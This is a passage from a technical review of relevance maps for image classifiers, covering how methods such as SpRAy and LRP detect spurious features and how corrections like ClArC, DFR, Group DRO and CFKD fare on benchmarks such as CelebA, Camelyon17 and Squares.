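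SpRAy also groups images by what the model relies on, which may not be the feature the researchers had in mind. On symmetric Squares, the model classified only 1.8% of the test images in its worst group correctly, so it relied almost entirely on the background. On symmetric CelebA Blond, the model classified 38.2% of its worst group correctly. Gender evidently influenced that model less, so SpRAy had a less distinct strategy to find. If an engineer wants to delete every image with a certain feature, relevance maps may miss those in which the model relied on something else.

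### Features that nobody suspects

Delzer and Bender knew which features they had planted. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images in one class. They counted a model as relying on the feature if adding it to other images made the model assign more than 85% of them to that class.

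The tests covered four attribution methods, but not LRP. The table shows the structural similarity (SSIM) between the maps of tagged images and a map that marks only the tag, for models that relied on the tag and models that did not.

| Method | Hand X-rays, relies on tag | Hand X-rays, does not | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
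| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods could highlight the tag, but they often did so even when the model hardly used it. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the tag slightly better for the model that did not rely on it. Such false alarms could lead a user to remove a harmless feature. LRP with the z+ rule may have the same problem, since its maps tend to highlight the same pixels whichever class the user asks about. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there.

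Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two kinds of model on images without the added feature, and concluded that the maps would not alert a user to the problem. On hand X-rays, every method except Guided Backpropagation had an SSIM between 0.35 and 0.39, which they would class as weak similarity. The maps differed, but a practitioner usually has only one model and can't make this comparison. A map also can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. Someone who inspects maps of the training images, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, has a better chance of noticing the problem.

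In a user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before, and some were told about possible spurious features. For a model that relied on such a feature, the uninformed participants gave a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model. Among informed participants, the median with SmoothGrad was also 3, and it fell to 2 only with a method that tests the model's sensitivity to a concept chosen in advance.

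Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute how Adebayo and colleagues measured the maps. In an artificial example, they tested how well two kinds of map matched a known spurious stripe. Ideal maps that marked only the stripe scored 1.000, but maps of pure noise scored 0.965. The gap is so small that it is hard to tell from the score whether an explanation contains any useful information.

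Cardozo and colleagues instead trained a classifier to tell from a map whether the model it came from relied on a spurious feature. For each of three features (a square, a stripe and noise), they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on maps from 140 of these models and tested it on maps from the other 60. They used Integrated Gradients, not LRP, on two collections of simple computer-generated shapes.

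On dSprites, a collection of flat shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On 3dshapes, which contains coloured objects in a room, it was right at least 98% of the time. It did almost as well on 3dshapes images from unaffected classes that did not contain the feature, although people could see nothing unusual in those maps. People may therefore overlook a problem even if the maps contain enough information to detect it. But the classifier needed maps from many models already known to rely on the same feature, and an engineer who doesn't suspect a feature can't produce those examples.

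## What happens when data or models are corrected on the strength of relevance maps?

An engineer who finds an unwanted feature can edit the training images, refit part of the model or change its hidden activations. Relevance maps usually help only at the start, to identify the feature and label the images that contain it. The correction then uses those labels, and would proceed the same way if a person had written them. Its success depends on the labels and, for several methods, on whether the model represents the feature separately from useful ones.

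### Editing the images

The simplest remedy is to delete every image that contains the unwanted feature and retrain the model. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, point out that this also discards the useful content of those images, which is a problem if data is scarce. If most images contain the feature, the engineer can instead delete the images without it, because a feature present in every image can't help the model tell classes apart.

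Masking an artefact keeps the rest of the image. In explanatory interactive learning, which Anders and colleagues describe, a person inspects explanations during training. When a map highlights an artefact, the person adds copies of the affected images with the highlighted pixels replaced by noise or another pattern. But the replacement can become a new artefact. If only horse photographs have a grey box in the corner, the box identifies horses as reliably as the copyright tag did. Putting the same box on images of every class avoids this. Repainting the corner to match its surroundings leaves less of a trace, but neither method helps with a colour cast, which isn't confined to one region.

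Another option is to paste the artefact into images of the other classes, so that it no longer goes with one label. For a watermark with pixel values $s$ and opacity $\alpha$, which is zero outside the watermark, the new image is

$$h(x) = (1-\alpha) \odot x + \alpha \odot s.$$

Adding a watermark is easier than removing one, because an opaque watermark destroys the pixels beneath it. Adding also requires fewer labels, since one clean copy of the watermark can be pasted onto every image, while removal requires finding every image that has it. An engineer who removed watermarks using SpRAy's labels would leave them in any images SpRAy missed and damage any it flagged by mistake.

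### Refitting the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) assumes that a biased network has also learned the right features but gives them too little weight in its last layer. It retrains only that layer, using the same number of images from each group, such as horses with a tag, horses without a tag, other animals with a tag, and other animals without a tag. If the smallest of these four groups has eight images, the whole set has only 32, and a single wrong label affects an eighth of a group.

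Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Group DRO) uses the same labels but trains every layer on all the images, giving more weight to groups the model does badly on.

### Estimating a direction for the artefact

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) methods represent an artefact as a direction $v$ in a hidden layer's activations. The engineer estimates $v$ by comparing the activations of images with and without the artefact, usually within one class so that differences between classes do not affect the estimate.

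Early versions trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets and used its weights as the direction. These weights can point away from the artefact, for the same reason that the classifier in the suppressor example gave weight to a column containing only noise. A pattern direction avoids this problem because it is the difference between the average activations of the two sets.

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, added artificial artefacts to images and measured how the activations changed on average. On VGG-16, the pattern directions had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with this change, while directions from classifiers and other regression methods stayed below 0.6. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, found weaker alignment on ResNet-18. They tested a green box in synthetic pictures of birds and a light reflection in photographs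 of skin lesions:

| Images used to estimate the direction | Box, pattern | Box, classifier | Reflection, pattern | Reflection, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with and without the artefact | 0.824 | 0.101 | 0.617 | 0.343 |
| Ordinary images from the dataset | 0.563 | 0.042 | 0.469 | 0.328 |

An engineer correcting a real dataset would normally have only ordinary images.

Dreyer and colleagues used LRP to see what each direction represented, propagating relevance back from the activations' component along $v$ instead of from a class score. On three of their four datasets, the maps highlighted the artefact about equally well for every type of direction, although the alignments were very different. A plausible map is therefore weak evidence that a direction is right.

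Random labelling errors shrink the difference between the groups' average activations, but on average they do not change the pattern direction it gives. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, for example, only six of the 30 people whom SpRAy put in one minority group belonged there. If the errors were random, the difference would be about a fifth of its true length, and with so few images, chance differences between people could easily outweigh it. Errors that are not random also change the direction. If SpRAy groups tissue images by a black bar instead of a colour cast, the direction will represent the bar.

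### Adding, projecting out or penalising the direction

Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) adds the artefact to images of all classes, either by pasting it in, as above, or by changing the activations in a hidden layer. It then fine-tunes the layers after that point so that they learn to ignore the artefact, which no longer distinguishes the classes.

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) instead sets every image's component along $v$ to the average for images without the artefact. If $a$ is the activation vector, $z$ the average activation of clean images, and $v$ has length 1, the corrected activations are

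$$h(a) = a - v\,v^{\top}(a - z).$$

Suppose a layer has one unit for the watermark and one for the shape of a horse, so that $v = (1, 0)$. Clean images average (1, 3). An image with activations (5, 2) becomes (1, 2), which leaves the horse unit unchanged. A-ClArC uses the same formula in hidden layers, but with the average of images that have the artefact. If that average is (6, 3), the same image becomes (6, 2).

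The result is worse if the direction overlaps with a useful feature. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a horse classifier that relies on hurdles, where the direction for hurdles overlaps with the direction for stripes. Suppose the two units now represent hurdles and stripes, the estimated direction is (0.8, 0.6), and clean horse pictures average (0, 0). A picture of a zebra with no hurdle has activations (0, 5). P-ClArC subtracts 3 times the direction and leaves (−2.4, 3.2). The stripe activation has fallen by more than a third, although the picture never contained the artefact.

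Their Reactive ClArC applies the projection only when a condition holds, such as the model predicting "horse", a separate detector finding a hurdle, or the hurdle having high relevance for the prediction. This last condition would use relevance scores each time the model runs, but the version they tested used predicted classes and detectors. They report that it did less harm to valid features than P-ClArC while keeping reliance on the artefacts low.

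Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which Dreyer and colleagues introduced, leaves the activations alone and fine-tunes the model with an extra penalty:

$$L_{\text{RR}} = \left(\nabla_a \tilde{f}(a) \cdot v\right)^2,$$

where $\tilde{f}$ is the part of the network above the chosen layer. The penalty is zero when a tiny step along $v$ would not change the output. Everything up to the chosen layer stays frozen, because otherwise the artefact's direction could move. The engineer can limit the penalty to one class, so that stripes stop counting towards "horse" but still count towards "zebra".

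If the direction is wrong, the penalty can fall to zero while the bias remains. In the hurdle example, if the output gives hurdles a weight of −1.5 and stripes a weight of 2, the penalty is (0.8 × −1.5 + 0.6 × 2)² = 0. The model still responds to hurdles, but they now count as evidence against the class. Like other measures based on gradients, the penalty also misses an effect that has levelled off.

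### The original ClArC experiments

Anders and colleagues first tested A-ClArC on handwritten digits, with 20% of the digits in one class coloured. The models were about 99% accurate on similar test data. When every test digit was coloured, some models' accuracy fell to 10%, the level expected if they assigned every digit to the coloured class. After fine-tuning with coloured digits in all classes, the models did almost as well on the all-coloured test set as on the ordinary one.

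They then used SpRAy to find artefacts in ImageNet and fine-tuned VGG-16 on 100 of its classes. For each artefact, they compared A-ClArC with a control given the same amount of fine-tuning on unmodified images. Pasting in the artefact clearly helped in two cases, a jigsaw pattern and Chinese characters across pictures of cartons. With the jigsaw pattern on every validation image, the control's accuracy collapsed, while A-ClArC reached about 50%. There was little to correct for watermarks on garbage trucks and rounded corners on pictures of stoles, because these artefacts had little effect on either model.

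Many artefacts, such as mannequin heads in the pictures of stoles, are hard to paste into other images. For these, Anders and colleagues added the estimated direction to the hidden activations of every test image. With P-ClArC in a middle layer, the average score for the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48 when they added the direction, and P-ClArC restored it to 0.87. (They scaled the scores so that the largest in each image had a size of 1.)

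This recovery is weak evidence because P-ClArC removes whatever someone adds along $v$, so it should pass even if $v$ has nothing to do with mannequins. Anders and colleagues accept that the test is not enough on its own, and their experiment with skin lesions shows why. In that dataset, coloured band-aids appear only beside one type of benign mole. Adding a valid band-aid direction should raise the predicted probability of that class, but the direction estimated from the raw pixels lowered it from 0.51 to 0.00. Even with this meaningless direction, P-ClArC raised the average probability of the correct class from 0.38 to 0.83.

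A direction from one of the last convolutional layers was much better. Adding it raised the probability of the benign class from 0.51 to 0.94, and P-ClArC reduced the relevance of the band-aids and increased that of the moles. However, the dataset has no malignant lesions with band-aids, so the experiment could not show whether the model would now diagnose such lesions correctly.

The coloured digits were a fairer test because Anders and colleagues changed the images themselves. P-ClArC improved accuracy when it used the estimated directions, but with random directions accuracy was much worse than with no correction. So the estimated directions must have contained real information about the colours.

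Entangled features caused problems in two cases. In the first, every stole picture with rounded corners also showed the same woman in the same blue stole. In a late layer, P-ClArC mainly reduced the relevance of the blue stole, and the relevance of the corners increased. In the second, a model classified faces as male or female with 94.02% accuracy and relied partly on shirt collars. The researchers estimated the collar direction from pictures of men only, and the direction also included visible ears. On pictures of women, the correction did not reliably suppress collars and sometimes treated long hair as a collar.

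In the last of the three layers tested, P-ClArC corrected 8.4% of the wrong predictions for men and 3.1% for women. It also made 0.4% of the correct predictions for men and 0.9% for women wrong. Overall accuracy fell because far more predictions had been correct before the change. Some loss is expected even when a correction works, because the artefact also helps on test images from the same source. A fall in accuracy on such images therefore can't show whether the correction removed a bias or a useful feature.

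### Corrections with true labels

Delzer and Bender avoided this ambiguity by measuring accuracy separately in each of the four groups and averaging the results. This average group accuracy gives small groups as much weight as large ones. They applied each method to the same biased ResNet-18 models, first using the true group labels:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
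|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 |
| CelebA Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| CelebA Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 |
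| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 |

Average accuracy can improve while the model fails badly on one group. On asymmetric CelebA Smiling, P-ClArC raised average accuracy from 59.4% to 65.6%, but the model still classified only 14.3% of its worst group correctly.

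DFR did little on most datasets because it had only 32 images, and the biased models usually classified all of them correctly already. On Follicles, it had 372 images and gained about ten points. Delzer and Bender note that DFR's developers recommend using images the model was not trained on, which might have made it more effective.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) had the best average in six of the nine settings and needs neither group labels nor relevance maps. An image generator alters each picture just enough to change the model's prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed as well. For example, if the generator makes a watermark bolder and the model now predicts "smiling", but the person still isn't smiling, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label. CFKD thus adds examples to the small groups instead of shrinking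 the large ones, as DFR does.

The teacher in these experiments was another network, trained on data with groups of equal size. None of the other methods had access to that data. In practice, a person would have to judge four altered pictures for every original, or 4,000 for each dataset of 1,000 images. CFKD also required the most computation of any method. It made no difference on asymmetric Camelyon17, and Delzer and Bender could not determine why.

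### Corrections with labels from SpRAy

Delzer and Bender repeated the corrections with SpRAy's labels in the five settings where those labels were usable. The models and correction methods stayed the same, so the comparison with true labels helps isolate what relevance maps contribute. Each cell gives the average group accuracy and, in brackets, the difference from the result with true labels.

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
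|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 (0.0) | 64.2 (+2.9) | 76.1 (−2.5) | 86.8 (+7.2) |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.8 (−5.1) | 76.8 (−0.3) | 76.2 (−9.0) | 90.4 (−2.0) |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 54.0 (−3.5) | 59.6 (+3.3) | 64.6 (−1.3) | 57.0 (−11.7) |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 77.5 (−4.3) | 77.0 (−4.0) | 76.5 (−5.0) | 75.8 (+0.7) |
| Follicles | 76.1 (−6.6) | 73.5 (−5.7) | 78.3 (+1.7) | 68.8 (−11.0) |

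Across these five settings, P-ClArC improved the average by about 14 points with true labels and 11 with SpRAy's, while RR-ClArC improved it by about 15 and 12. SpRAy's labels preserved roughly three quarters of the benefit. But that fraction excludes the four settings where SpRAy produced no usable labels, and the usable labels came mostly from hand-drawn clusters.

Individual results are much less reliable. On Follicles, RR-ClArC with SpRAy's labels scored below the uncorrected model's 72.5%. On symmetric Squares, it did 7.2 points better with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones, although only about three of the 1,000 labels differed. On asymmetric Squares, P-ClArC did 9.0 points worse with SpRAy's labels, although only about seven differed. These differences are probably due more to chance than to the labels, so it is hard to say how much of the 11-point losses on CelebA Smiling and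 Follicles came from SpRAy.

Much of this randomness came from choosing the final model. For each ClArC method, Delzer and Bender tried many settings and kept the one with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. Except in Follicles, each minority group had only two validation images. The group's measured accuracy could therefore be only 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image could shift the average over the four groups by 12.5 points. With enough settings, at least one is likely to classify these images correctly by luck.

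On CelebA Smiling, the direction estimated from SpRAy's labels was good enough that one of the 20 RR-ClArC models with the best validation results would have done about as well on the test data as the best model with true labels. But the validation images also had wrong labels, which led Delzer and Bender to choose a worse model. On Follicles, choosing a model by its validation results with SpRAy's labels worked no better than choosing one at random. Even with true labels, the P-ClArC model chosen on Follicles scored 76.6%, while using a pattern direction instead of the classifier's weights would have given 81.1%.

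An engineer who uses SpRAy to avoid labelling a whole dataset could still check the validation images by hand. In these experiments, that would have meant labelling 200 images instead of 1,000.

### Do corrected models attend less to the artefact?

Researchers can also use relevance maps to check a correction after making it. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-50 to recognise smiling faces in CelebA photographs. They selected the training images so that smiling was correlated with wearing a necktie or, in another experiment, a hat. They then corrected the model in several ways and used LRP and Integrated Gradients to compare its relevance maps before and after correction.

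For each image, they drew a rectangle roughly where the tie or hat would be. They measured the rectangle's share of the total relevance, the average fall in relevance inside it, and the proportion of its pixels whose relevance fell, and tested whether the fall was statistically significant. They measured fairness with equalized odds, which takes the larger of the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate between people with and without a tie. The test images were balanced so that wearing a tie did not predict smiling.

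The tie area had considerable relevance in the uncorrected model. A-ClArC reduced it for all groups, and RR-ClArC almost eliminated it for most. Neither method directly optimises fairness, but both improved equalized odds. Both also made the model less accurate. One of two methods that fine-tune the model against an adversary had the best equalized odds and also shifted relevance away from the tie. Sztukiewicz and colleagues conclude that improving fairness and moving relevance away from a protected attribute are linked in both directions.

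One method in their own results is an exception. It changed only the score above which the model predicts "smiling". This can improve fairness by making error rates more equal, but it left the maps unchanged because the network still computed the same scores.

### Falling relevance without less bias

Relevance on an artefact can also fall while the bias remains, because the model may switch to a redundant feature, as with the two hospital columns. Suppose neckties and shirt collars almost always appear together, and a correction changes a model's score from 4 × tie + smile to 4 × collar + smile. The model makes nearly the same predictions, but the relevance inside a rectangle around the tie falls, so the correction appears to have worked. Comparing error rates for people with and without ties would still reveal the bias.

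Some measures of relevance can improve even if the model relies on the tie as much as before. If the tie contributes 2 to a total of 10, its share is 20%. If the face then contributes more and the total rises to 20, the tie's share falls to 10%, although it still adds 2. Measures that keep the sign of the relevance can also mislead, because the uncorrected model gave the tie area strong negative relevance for smiling people with ties. A change from −0.2 to −0.5 would count as a fall of 0.3, although the tie now influences the model's output more strongly.

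Training a model to produce better maps makes the maps weaker evidence that it has stopped using a feature. Some correction methods directly penalise attribution in regions that a person has marked as irrelevant. Anders and colleagues warn that such training may change the explanation without changing how the model uses the feature, as in the deliberately altered networks described earlier. RR-ClArC's penalty is less direct because it applies to a gradient in a hidden layer, but LRP maps also depend on gradients or on the weights that determine them. A lower penalty and a cleaner map are therefore not independent evidence that the correction worked.

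The garbage truck case shows how far relevance maps and model behaviour can diverge, even without a penalty on the explanation. In the example that Anders and colleagues show, A-ClArC steadily reduced the watermark's relevance over ten rounds of fine-tuning, while the control reduced it only weakly. But when they pasted the watermark onto every validation image, the corrected model was at best very slightly more accurate than the control.
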